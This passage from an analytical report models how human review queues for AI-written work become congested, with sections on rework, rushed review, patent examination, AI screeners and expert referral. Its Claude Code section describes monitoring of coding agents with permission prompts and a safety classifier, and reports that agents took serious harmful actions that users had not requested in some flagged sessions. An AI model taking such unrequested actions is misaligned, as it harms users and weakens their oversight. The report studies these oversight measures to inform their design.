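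If λτ_A is at least C, the team is overloaded even when every task is AI-assisted. In the example, this happens from about 1.18 tasks per hour. AI assistance also can't relieve an overloaded team if an assisted task takes as much human time as a manual one. A small decline in the quality of drafts can be enough to overload a team. At 1.1 tasks per hour, a rise in the share of escaped errors from 15% to 18% increases the average human time per assisted task from 0.85 to 0.92 hours, which overloads the team even if it uses AI for every task. An organisation can miss this if the rework falls on another department or on customers, because the AI route then appears to take less human time than it does.

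A review queue that is stable at today's arrival rate may not stay stable. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) considers institutions that accept submissions from anyone, such as patent offices and scientific journals. If the total review load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however large the initial margin. When load grows by 30% a year, a one-off doubling of capacity delays this by only 2.6 years. Naito assumes these growth rates, and the argument fails if capacity can grow by the same percentage as the load.

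### What agents change about the queue

In a team of people who both write and review code, a long review queue takes time away from writing, so fewer new changes arrive. When agents write the code, this balancing loop disappears unless someone builds it in, because agents do not otherwise slow down when reviewers fall behind. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula for the average wait in a queue also assumes that tasks arrive independently, which may not hold when agents submit them.

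A shared trigger can make many agents act at once. Suppose one failed test wakes every coding agent at nine in the morning, and all twelve of the day's changes arrive together. Utilisation is still 75%, but the average change waits 2 hours and 45 minutes and the last one waits five and a half hours. Kingman's approximation takes account of such bursts:

W_q ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (c_a² + c_s²)/2 × E[S]

Here c_s² is the squared coefficient of variation of service times, as before, and c_a² is the same measure for the times between arrivals. Independent arrivals have a c_a² of 1, so the approximation reduces to the earlier formula. It is most accurate when utilisation is close to 100%.

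Software work was bursty before agents became common. In *Bursts and Triggers*, Qarkaxhija, Capraro and colleagues (2025) studied 51 open-source projects and found that commits, or saved changes to code, came in strong bursts. On their scale, 0 means independent events and 1 means extreme bursts. A score of 0.5 would correspond to a c_a² of 9. With a c_s² of 1, arrivals that uneven would make the average wait about five times as long as independent arrivals would. The effect on reviewers would probably be smaller, because the measure includes nights and weekends, when reviewers are often away too, and because a developer may save many commits before asking for a review.

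Kingman's approximation suggests that bursts make the variance wedge less severe, whereas Bartolucci and Vivo expect them to make it worse. Bursts add the same amount to the variability factor on both routes, but on the manual route that amount is multiplied by higher congestion and a longer mean time. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example at 0.6 tasks per hour, the AI-assisted team has the shorter wait once c_a² is above about 1.6. Bursts lengthen the wait on both routes, but they make a saving in average time more valuable. This analysis assumes that escaped errors remain independent of one another, which may not hold if the agents share a model.

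Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model an AI system that handles routine cases and passes risky ones to human experts. Its errors are not independent, because from time to time it becomes less reliable on all its cases at once. Suppose it normally passes on 100 cases a day to experts who can handle 150. If a bad spell doubles this to 200, the backlog grows by 50 cases a day. After four such days, 200 cases are waiting, and the experts need four normal days to clear them. They show that if arrivals are too high or bad spells too frequent, no rule for choosing which cases to pass on can keep both errors and waiting times within bounds.

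Rejected work can also come back. In a feedback queue, which the mathematician Lajos Takács analysed in 1963, each finished job returns to the back of the line with probability p. Some of the returning jobs return again, so λ new jobs lead to

λ(1 + p + p² + …) = λ/(1 − p)

jobs in all. This is the same sum as for repairs that create new faults, with p as the loop gain. The next table applies it to the software team, which receives twelve new changes a day. Times are in working hours, and as before c² = 1.

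| Share of reviewed changes that return | Reviews per day | Utilisation | Average time until final approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 75% | 2 hours |
| 10% | 13.3 | 83% | 3.3 hours |
| 20% | 15 | 94% | 10 hours |
| 25% | 16 | 100% | No limit |

Sending back one change in five adds only three reviews a day, but the average change then takes five times as long to pass review.

Bartolucci and Vivo describe rework as a feedback stream, but their formula adds it to the original task as if people did both in one sitting. If rework instead returns later as a separate job, the average wait per visit at 0.6 tasks per hour falls from 1.00 to about 0.78 hours, because short reviews no longer get stuck behind combined jobs. But 15% of tasks now wait twice, so total waiting per task is about 0.90 hours, still more than the manual team's 0.83. The two routes now have equal waits at about 0.69 tasks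 per hour, down from 0.76. This more realistic treatment of rework therefore narrows the range of arrival rates at which the review route has the longer wait, but does not eliminate it.

Agents can strengthen the loop by answering one rejection with several new attempts. If reviewers reject 40% of changes and an agent submits two alternatives for each rejection, each review leads to 0.8 more on average (the loop gain), and each original change leads to five reviews in total. With three alternatives the gain is 1.2, and no amount of review capacity is enough unless the rejection rate falls.

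An agent may also resubmit work because review is slow, like the planning agent that assigned more repair agents while the first fixes were waiting for tests. Work then arrives faster as the queue grows, which lengthens the queue further in a reinforcing loop. Bartolucci and Vivo leave this case for future work, but suggest that repeated requests could keep a team stuck in a congested state.

Submissions can also rise when review improves. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studies software projects on GitHub before and after they adopted an AI reviewer. Submissions from people rose by about 8%, and those from bots by about 5%. In a queue at 90% utilisation, 8% more work of the same kind would nearly quadruple the wait. These figures don't show whether the AI reviewer saves people enough time to offset the increase.

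### Review queues in real software teams

The most detailed measurements come from one mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and about 196,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes submitted for review, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output per engineer with AI. By April 2026, AI tools wrote about 90% of pull requests.

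| Measure | Change after AI adoption |
|---|---|
| Pull requests | 3.1 times as many |
| People who review | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | About 2 times as many |
| Median size of a pull request | From 35 to 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | From 89% to 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | From about 39% to 21% |

If every pull request had still needed the same amount of human time, utilisation would have doubled, and any team already busy more than half the time would have become overloaded. Delays did grow at first. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion before the surge, and at least about 114 hours at the peak. In 2026 that minimum was still about 73 hours.

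The company avoided a permanent overload mainly by sending a smaller share of its work through full human review. The number of pull requests tripled while the share with a written comment nearly halved, so the number with a comment grew about 1.7 times, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. This is roughly what we would expect if careful review had a fixed capacity and the rest of the work bypassed it. A model in which every task gets the same review doesn't describe that response.

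The growth was also much faster than in Naito's example. If it continued at that pace, a company whose volume triples in just over a year would gain only about eight months by doubling its review capacity.

He and colleagues also compared pull requests with and without the company's AI label, adjusting for author, month and size. After the June 2025 goal, labelled ones took about 15% longer to receive a first human review and about 20% longer from then until completion. These differences don't directly measure congestion, because if reviewers took pull requests in order of arrival, both kinds would wait equally long for a first review. Reviewers may instead have put off the AI-written changes or needed more time to understand them.

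The data show little sign of the rework that drives the variance wedge. AI-written pull requests did not go through more rounds of revision, and a smaller share of them reversed earlier changes. In the week after an AI-written pull request, authors were about five percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix, but also about five points more likely to submit a new feature, so they may just have been busier. He and colleagues could link a fix to an earlier change only through its author and the part of the code base, and they had no records of defects or outages. Errors that passed review may therefore have caused work that these measures missed.

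Surveys support the claim that review volume has risen. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of the reviewers surveyed said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). The median developer spent 6–10 hours a week on review. Among those asked how their reviewing had changed, 56% said they now spent more effort checking that a change solved the right problem, and 15% disagreed. The time per review may therefore be rising along with the number of reviews, and utilisation depends on the product of the two. Only about 9% of the developers contacted took part, and those with a heavy review load may have been more willing to answer.

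The evidence from public projects is less consistent. GitHub's own counts, in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, show that merged pull requests rose from about 25 million a month in January 2023 to more than 90 million, but not how many needed a person's attention. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another agent pull request. This overlap could come from bursts of submissions, but by Little's law it could equally come from slow review of evenly spaced ones.

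Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, report that agents' pull requests are merged several times faster than people's. But *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) reports a longer median time to merge for agents than for people. Part of the difference may come from which projects and agents each study covers. Agarwal and colleagues warn that some trends in their data reverse under other reasonable choices, such as whether to count the developer who started an agent as an independent reviewer.

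They report that in mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests from people. Humans had therefore gone from reviewing fewer than 50 of every hundred merged pull requests from agents to reviewing about 86. Reviewers' workload from agents would have grown by at least 70% even if the number of pull requests had stayed the same.

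*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives only weak support for the pattern that Bartolucci and Vivo assume, with many quick tasks and a few that take much more effort. Of 33,707 pull requests from agents, 28.3% were merged within a minute, while others drew long discussions. Nobody can review a change properly in under a minute, so the quick merges probably reflect skipped review rather than short review. About 98% of them came from a single agent, OpenAI's Codex. The paper also defines "high cost" as the top fifth of pull requests by number of reviews and comments, so any data set would have a "high cost" fifth.

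The field data therefore fit the general prediction that delays grow when arrivals outpace reviewers, but they do not test the variance wedge, because time to merge combines waiting, reviewing and revising, and includes nights and weekends. A proper test would require measuring the hours of human attention each change took, including any rework weeks later. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that the rare, very long cases are the hardest to measure.

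## How does a backlog change the quality of human review?

The queue formulas treat review time as fixed, but reviewers may spend less time on each change when the queue is long. This shortens the queue, at least for a while, so it acts as a balancing loop. Hurried reviewers also miss more errors, and some of those errors return as rework, which takes up time needed for new changes. The queue then grows again and reviewers hurry more, which is a reinforcing loop. Whether a busy team recovers depends on which loop is stronger.

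### An invented example

Suppose a team receives 80 items a day and has 480 minutes to deal with them, or 6 minutes per item. Each escaped error takes the team 30 minutes to repair. The probability that an item still lets an error through after r minutes of review is

p(r) = 0.02 + 0.28 e^(−0.5r)

With no review, 30% of items let an error through. Each minute of review removes about 39% of the avoidable errors that remain, and 2% of items let one through however long the reviewers look. The formula has the same form as the one Bartolucci and Vivo use for escaped errors, but all the numbers here are made up. The total human time per item is the review time plus the average repair time:

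T(r) = r + 30 p(r)

| Minutes of review per item | Escaped errors per day | Review minutes per day | Repair minutes per day | Total minutes per day | Total minutes per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 400 | 103 | 503 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 320 | 139 | 459 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 240 | 198 | 438 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 160 | 295 | 455 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 15.2 | 80 | 456 | 536 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 24.0 | 0 | 720 | 720 | 9.0 |

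A team that spends five minutes on every item cannot keep up, so reviewing slightly faster helps. Four-minute and two-minute reviews take almost the same total time, but the team misses more than twice as many errors with two-minute reviews. The team cannot keep up with one-minute reviews either, because they require 536 minutes a day and it has only 480.

Cutting a review by a minute adds about 4.2 e^(−0.5r) minutes of repairs, which is less than a minute as long as reviews take more than about 2.9 minutes. Below that, every further cut creates more work than it saves, but the team can still keep up until reviews are down to about 1.6 minutes, when the total reaches the available 6 minutes. If reviews are slightly longer than this tipping point, the backlog shrinks and reviewers can take more time again, but if they are slightly shorter, the backlog grows and reviewers hurry even more.

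A team can fall too far behind to catch up. Suppose 80 items arrive each day, and reviewers normally spend four minutes on each but take off one minute for every 40 items waiting. If the whole team misses a day, 80 items pile up and reviews shrink to two minutes. The team then finishes about 84 items a day and clears the backlog in about 13 working days. If the team misses a day and a half, 120 items pile up and reviews shrink to one minute. The team then finishes only about 72 items a day, so the backlog keeps growing, and within about three days the reviewers are approving everything unread.

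A higher workload brings the tipping point closer. With 80 items a day, the team can keep up with any review time between about 1.6 and 4.5 minutes. With 85 items, the range narrows to between 2.1 and 3.8 minutes. With 88, the team can't keep up at any review time.

The example assumes that escaped errors come back at once. If they take weeks, cutting each review from four minutes to one frees 240 minutes a day immediately and adds about 317 minutes of daily repairs later. Until then, the cut looks like a success. If the repairs fall on customers or another department, the reviewers' queue has no tipping point, because shorter reviews always relieve it. The number of escaped errors still more than triples.

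Quality could even appear to improve in the team's records. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected ones accumulate. In the example, 24 items with errors arrive each day. Reviewers catch about 19 of them in four-minute reviews but 9 in one-minute reviews, so a manager who counts rejections would think the number of bad items had fallen by half.

### When checking less is rational

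Reviewers do not have to treat every item alike. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who glances at an AI draft, estimates the probability π that it contains an error, and then decides how long to check it. The reviewer chooses the review time r that minimises

θr + Kπe^(−κr)

Here θ is the cost of an hour of the reviewer's attention, which comes from the delay it imposes on everything else in the queue. K is the cost of an escaped error, and κ is how quickly review removes errors. At the start of a review, each hour of checking would save κKπ. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if κKπ is larger than θ, which gives a threshold of

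π* = θ/(κK)

Drafts with an estimated risk below the threshold π* pass unread. The reviewer checks riskier drafts until the remaining risk falls to π*, so that much risk remains in every draft the reviewer has checked.

A busier queue raises both the cost of attention and the threshold. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, the number of drafts stays the same but more of them are risky. Utilisation rises only from 50% to 62%, but the average wait more than doubles, from 0.75 to 1.76 hours. The cost of attention triples, and the threshold rises from 0.106 to 0.329. The table applies their formula to four drafts.

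| Estimated risk of an error | Review time when risky drafts are rarer | Review time when risky drafts are common |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 minutes | None |
| 30% | 31 minutes | None |
| 60% | 52 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 80% | 60 minutes | 27 minutes |

A draft with a 30% risk of error goes from half an hour of checking to none because the drafts as a whole have become worse. Bartolucci and Vivo add that busy periods such as the end of a quarter often bring harder cases too, so scrutiny may fall when a team needs it most.

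Bartolucci and Vivo's equations can also have several solutions for the same team. Some describe a short queue with careful checks, and others a long queue with a high threshold. They report the least congested solution and leave open how a team might move between solutions.

Bartolucci and Vivo probably overstate the effect because they keep K fixed as the queue grows, even though they say K may include the time needed to correct an error. If the same team reviews items and corrects errors, a longer queue makes its time more valuable by the same proportion for both tasks. In the invented example, repair time is the only harm an error causes, so the value of time cancels out, and a reviewer who wants to minimise total work should spend 2.9 minutes on each item however long the queue is. If errors also cause other harm, the best review time is longer in quiet periods and falls toward 2.9 minutes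 in busy ones, but never below that.

A reviewer who fully accounts for future repairs would therefore never reach the tipping point at 1.6 minutes. A team might still reach it because the repairs fall on other people or come too late to influence the reviewer's choice, or because the reviewer pays less attention without deciding to.

### Fatigue and misplaced trust

Naito notes that fatigue or overload can reduce a team's effective review capacity even if its hours stay the same. In the invented example, fatigue could lower the rate at which review removes errors from 0.5 to 0.4 per minute. The lowest possible total time per item would then rise from about 5.5 to 6.1 minutes, more than the 6 available. This fairly small drop in concentration would overload the team no matter how long it spent reviewing each item.

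Misplaced trust can lead reviewers to underestimate risk. A reviewer who has seen months of good work from an agent may put the risk of a draft at 5% when it is really 30%, and approve it even when there is no backlog. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily automation bias. Naito argues that better models make this harder to avoid, because people check less when errors are rare and so miss a disproportionate share of those that remain.

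A long queue, fatigue and misplaced trust can all lead reviewers to check work more briefly and miss more errors, but they should respond to different remedies. A reviewer who rushes because of the queue should still look closely at the riskiest drafts, and should check more carefully as soon as the queue clears. A tired reviewer may miss even obvious problems, and should improve after a break even if the queue is no shorter. A reviewer who trusts an agent too much will check its work lightly even on a quiet day, and may become stricter after a bad surprise.

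An operator could look for these differences in review logs, though the causes often occur together. Bartolucci and Vivo note that their result fits earlier findings that people become more complacent about automation under heavy load, but they show that a reviewer without this bias could behave similarly.

### Slow erosion and sudden collapse

*Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* (Oliva and Sterman, 2001) uses a system dynamics model to examine why service quality tends to decline. Employees with more customers than they can serve properly may work longer hours or spend less time on each customer. Oliva and Sterman calibrated the model to a lending centre at a British bank, using statistical estimates, interviews, observations and archival data. They found that temporary shortages of staff time could permanently lower the standard of service, because the standard people aim for adjusts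 to what they have recently been able to deliver.

The outcome of this kind of trap depends on how quickly the standard adjusts compared with how long the pressure lasts. Suppose a busy spell in the invented example cuts reviews from four minutes to two. If the reviewers still think of four minutes as normal when the backlog clears, they will return to it. If the spell lasts long enough for two minutes to become normal, they may stay there. The queue length would not prompt them to change back, because each item takes about 5.7 minutes in total either way, even though twice as many errors escape with two-minute reviews.

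The team now spends 160 minutes a day on reviews instead of 320, so it may appear to have people to spare. A manager who plans staffing from current review times could make the change harder to reverse.

Oliva and Sterman attribute the problem partly to services being intangible and labour-intensive. Human review is both, since a careful approval looks the same as a careless one in a log, and reviewers cannot easily exercise more judgement without spending more time. Oliva and Sterman also point out that customers use a service as staff provide it, so it cannot be made in advance and stored. This applies less well to code changes, which can wait in a queue until reviewers have time.

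Other systems seem to cope well until they suddenly fail. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) models people who face a steady stream of small interruptions. They know how to handle each one, but unresolved interruptions accumulate. An interruption handled wrongly remains unresolved until someone gets it right.

Stress in the model depends on how fast people would have to work to clear the stock of unresolved interruptions within a minute, compared with their normal pace of ten a minute. Moderate stress makes them work faster, but too much makes them lose track, fixate on the wrong problem and make mistakes. This inverted-U relationship is called the Yerkes–Dodson law. On the rising side of the curve, a larger stock makes people resolve more interruptions, which creates a balancing loop. On the falling side, it makes them resolve fewer, which creates a reinforcing loop.

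When interruptions arrive at a steady rate below people's maximum pace, there are two levels of stress at which people resolve them as fast as they arrive. The lower level is stable, and the higher one is the tipping point. As the arrival rate approaches that maximum, the two levels get closer until the slightest disturbance can cause a collapse. The safe range of review times in the invented example narrows in the same way.

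In one simulation, Rudolph and Repenning doubled the arrival rate for one minute, and the stock of unresolved interruptions rose and then returned to normal. In another, they raised the arrival rate by 120% for one minute. Performance improved at first, but by about the seventh minute people were resolving fewer interruptions than were arriving. The stock then grew rapidly, even though arrivals had returned to normal.

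Irregular arrivals can have the same effect without any unusual event. When Rudolph and Repenning doubled the random variation in arrivals while keeping the average the same, the system collapsed after about an hour, though it had survived the original variation. In 1,000 simulations at the lowest of twelve levels of variation, the time to collapse ranged from 78 to 15,000 minutes, so a long period without collapse is weak evidence that a system is safe.

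In the model, people resolve interruptions faster at first as the stock grows, then more slowly, and this slowdown is a possible warning sign. To notice it, a review team would have to track correct decisions, for example by rechecking a sample later. The number of approvals per day would not reveal it, because reviewers who have stopped reading can approve very quickly. Rudolph and Repenning also warn that stopping to rethink during such a crisis can make it worse, because the stock keeps growing meanwhile.

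Rudolph and Repenning drew their evidence from existing case studies and psychological research, and did not test their model on measured workloads. One case is the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, which followed a series of minor disruptions to normal procedure and killed 583 people. Another is the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the US warship Vincennes in 1988, which killed 290. Both accidents had other possible causes, including unclear communication and the design of the ship's displays, so we cannot tell from them how much the number of interruptions mattered. The Yerkes–Dodson law is controversial. It comes from experiments that gave mice electric shocks, although Rudolph and Repenning argue that studies of people working under severe time pressure support it.

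The model covers only interruptions that people must resolve to survive, physically or socially, and explicitly excludes annoyances such as e-mail. A queue of code changes that can wait overnight is therefore probably outside its scope. Supervising several agents while they act on a live system is closer to the situation it describes.

### Less time for each patent application

Patent offices provide some of the best evidence on how time affects the quality of review. A US patent examiner has a set number of hours for each application and has to allow it unless they find grounds to reject it. Examiners who are short of time are therefore more likely to approve an application. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the hours by roughly 10–15%, and examiners at the top grade get about half as much time as those at the bottom.

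Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The additional patents were of below-average quality, which suggests the examiners were not simply getting better at recognising good applications.

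Because the study compares examiners with themselves, lasting differences in how strict they are cannot explain the result. But besides changing the time limit, a promotion may give an examiner more confidence or independence, and either could make them more willing to grant patents.

The two researchers later extended the work to 1.4 million applications, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Examiners at pay grade 14 had a grant rate 29% higher than those at grade 7. The researchers estimated that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. They projected this from the differences between examiners, since the office had not doubled anyone's time.

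These findings support one link of the loop, from shorter checks to more missed errors. They do not show that a backlog shortens checks, because the patent office sets the time limits by pay grade. Nor do they show that errors come back as work for the same people. A company may discover years later that a patent is invalid, and a court, rather than the examiner, may have to deal with it.

### Approval prompts in Claude Code

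People who work with coding agents may have to make hundreds of small review decisions a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that an AI classifier would take over most of these decisions for many users. The classifier blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's environment.

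Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. This alone does not show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they did object when a decision seemed important.

A controlled test provides more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

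| Measure | Testers | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked | 143 of 1,053 | 937 of 1,053 |
| Share blocked | 13.6% | 89% |
| Blocked by one but allowed by the other | 6 | 800 |

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate did not change. The testers had no queue of other people's work, so concern about delaying others cannot explain the decline. Fatigue, habit, growing trust or a wish to finish the job could explain it.

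Differences between testers may also have contributed. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between testers who saw it early and testers who saw it late. If the command's position depended on how the session went, testers who click through prompts quickly could be overrepresented among those who saw it after 50 prompts.

The artificial setting could have affected the result in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful than a developer working on a real product. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore good evidence that people can miss obvious dangers among routine prompts, but a poor estimate of how often developers miss them at work.

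Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and says that teams and enterprises using auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. Both publications advise users to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

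Data from real use point in the same direction as the test, but the comparison is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work, and a model judged how serious each action was.

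Many users had already reduced the number of decisions they had to make. According to Anthropic, 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off. This resembles the rising threshold in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, except that these settings let through even the riskiest actions.

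Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), gives a more favourable picture of experienced users. It analysed how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reports, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

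On this reading, a high approval rate need not mean people have stopped supervising. An operator who counts only rejected prompts would miss the interruptions. A simpler explanation is that some of the extra interruptions may just replace refusals. A user who is asked to approve each action can stop Claude by refusing permission, while a user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt it. The figures also don't show how many harmful actions the experienced users caught, and an interruption comes too late to stop a command that deletes a folder in less than a second.

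## Does an AI screener relieve the human reviewers?

Anthropic's classifier in Claude Code makes most permission decisions in place of a person. A more cautious arrangement keeps human approval for every release but adds an AI screener, a model that accepts or rejects other models' outputs before a person sees them. In the invented software team, the screener would read each change from the coding agents, send back the ones it rejects and pass the rest to the two reviewers.

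### A network of three pools

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, model this arrangement as a network of AI workers, AI screeners and human reviewers. Each output goes either to the screener or straight to the reviewers' queue. Outputs that the screener accepts join the same queue, and those it rejects return to the workers. A task is complete only when a person approves it. If the person rejects it, a worker tries again. Tasks that wait too long for a worker may leave the system unfinished. The aim is to complete as many tasks as possible per unit of time, with more weight on important ones.

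The screener can make a false rejection, which sends a good output back to a worker for an unnecessary attempt, or a false acceptance, which lets through a bad output that a person still has to catch. Rework competed with new changes for the reviewers' time in the single queue, but here it also competes with new tasks for the workers' time.

Random arrivals make such a network hard to solve exactly, so Lin and Zhang use a fluid model, which replaces random flows with their averages. Twelve changes that arrive at irregular times during an eight-hour day become a steady stream of one and a half per hour. The best routing then follows from a few linear conditions: work must leave each pool as fast as it enters, and no pool can exceed its capacity. But work in a fluid model waits only once a pool is full, so the model can show how much work gets done but not the long waits that build up at 90%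 or 95% utilisation.

### Fewer reviews, more attempts

Suppose workers have a 60% chance of getting a task right on each attempt, regardless of earlier attempts. The screener rejects 20% of good outputs and accepts 30% of bad ones. The human reviewers never make a mistake. The table follows 100 outputs.

| | No screener | Screener |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs that reach a person | 60 | 48 |
| Bad outputs that reach a person | 40 | 12 |
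| Tasks completed | 60 | 48 |
| Human reviews per completed task | 100 / 60 = 1.67 | 60 / 48 = 1.25 |
| Worker attempts per completed task | 100 / 60 = 1.67 | 100 / 48 = 2.08 |

The screener saves a quarter of the human reviews and adds a quarter to the workers' attempts. If a is the share of outputs that are right, f the rate of false rejections and m the rate of false acceptances, the general formulas are

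attempts per completed task = 1 / (a(1 − f))

reviews per completed task = 1 + (1 − a)m / (a(1 − f))

If reviewers are busy 95% of the time, a quarter fewer reviews would reduce that to 71%. By the queue formula, the average wait would fall by about 87% if review times stayed the same.

But review times might change. Lin and Zhang assume that a person takes equally long, on average, to review outputs from either route. If a reviewer needs 30 minutes to approve a good change but 5 to reject a bad one, human time per completed task falls only from about 33 minutes to 31, because the screener mostly removes the quick reviews.

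Under the formula, every completed task also needs at least one review, because a person must approve it. A screener could therefore save at most 40% of reviews when workers are 60% accurate, and at most 5% when they are 95% accurate. It reduces reviews only if it accepts good outputs more often than bad ones, which means f + m must be less than 100%.

### Four regimes

How much to screen depends on which pool is the bottleneck. Lin and Zhang assume there are always more tasks waiting than the workers can handle, and then increase the number of human reviewers. In the example, the workers can make up to 100 attempts a day and the screener can check up to 60 outputs. The table shows the best policy at four levels of human review capacity, and the output if the screener is always as busy as possible.

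| Human reviews possible per day | Best share to screen | Tasks completed | Completed with no screening | Completed with maximum screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 24 | 18 | 24 |
| 60 | 71% | 43.2 | 36 | 43.2 |
| 90 | 25% | 57 | 54 | 52.8 |
| 110 | 0% | 60 | 60 | 52.8 |

At 30 reviews a day, the human reviewers are the bottleneck. The workers have spare time for rework, so having the AI screen everything makes the best use of the reviewers.

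With 60, the screener is full. It checks 60 outputs a day, and another 24 go directly to people who would otherwise be idle.

When people can review 90 outputs, the workers are the bottleneck, and more screening lowers output. The workers make 100 attempts, only 10 more than people can review, so screening 25 outputs and rejecting 10 of them is just enough. Screening 60 would lead to 24 rejections, leave 14 reviews unused and throw away more good work. The team would then complete fewer tasks than with no screener, even though the screener would be as accurate as before.

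Once people can review all 100 outputs, screening only creates rework, so the best policy is to bypass the screener.

An operator can usually add AI workers more easily than human reviewers. If there are always enough workers, the two regimes with reduced or no screening disappear, and the team should screen as much as it can. The extra attempts then use computing time but don't reduce the number of completed tasks. Lin and Zhang find that, for a fixed computing budget, the best split moves from screeners toward workers as the number of reviewers grows.

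### Which tasks to screen first

A screener may be strict on some classes of task and lenient on others. In one of Lin and Zhang's examples, workers are wrong 30% of the time on each of two classes, and the screener cannot check everything.

| | Lenient screening | Strict screening |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs rejected | 5% | 15% |
| Bad outputs accepted | 40% | 10% |
| Accepted outputs that are good | 85% | 95% |
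| Rejected outputs that were good | 16% | 28% |

When human reviewers are scarce, as many of their reviews as possible should end in approval. The class with strict screening should therefore get priority, because 95% of the outputs that pass its screening are good.

When workers are scarce, the team screens only enough to keep the reviewers from being overloaded. A rejection from either class spares a person one review, but it discards a good output 28% of the time under strict screening and 16% under lenient screening. The team therefore shifts priority to the lenient class. At some intermediate levels of human capacity, splitting the screener's time between the classes completes more work than giving it all to either one.

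A person's comments on a rejected output may help the worker do better next time. Lin and Zhang therefore also ask whether to screen first attempts or attempts made after such comments when people and screeners are busy but workers are not. Under their condition, screening first attempts is better unless workers are wrong more than about 62% of the time.

### Simulations of the routing policy

Lin and Zhang turn the fluid solution into two rules. The system sends a randomly chosen share of each class's outputs to the screener, using the proportions from the fluid model. It also gives workers a task from a class only while the number of tasks in progress in that class is below a target.

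They simulated 20 randomly generated systems, each with three to five classes of task, at six sizes. At the smallest size, the policy completed 0.69% less work on average than the fluid model's upper limit. At ten times that size or more, the gap was below 0.1%.

They then compared the policy with three others that gave a worker any waiting task as soon as the worker was free. Screening everything overloaded the screener when there were many reviewers, and screening nothing completed little work when there were few. The third policy used the recommended routing and completed as many tasks as the full policy, but its queues kept growing because it did not limit new work.

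These tests check the policy's mathematics, because the simulated screeners fit the model's assumptions. The screeners accepted 10–25% of bad outputs in the 20 random systems and, in the comparison of policies, 10% or 40% depending on the class of task. In both sets of tests, their errors were independent from one attempt to the next. The simulations report completed work and whether queues kept growing, but not how long tasks waited.

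### Sending only risky cases to busy experts

In Wang and Rachev's model, which an earlier section introduced for its spells of unreliability, most cases never reach a person. An algorithm gives each case a risk score s between 0 and 1, and a controller decides whether to accept the algorithm's decision or refer the case to an expert. The system's state consists of q, the number of cases waiting for or receiving expert attention, and θ, the algorithm's current reliability. The best rule is to refer a case if

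c(s, θ) ≥ h + D(q, θ)

Here c is the expected cost of letting the algorithm decide, h is the direct cost of an expert's review, and D is the future cost of adding one more case to the queue. Since c rises with the risk score, the controller refers every case above a threshold score and none below it.

In Wang and Rachev's simulation, h is 2, and c is 50s² when the algorithm is reliable and 100s² when it is not. The next table gives the resulting thresholds for three invented values of D.

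| Cost of one more case in the queue | Threshold when reliable | Threshold when unreliable |
|---|---|---|
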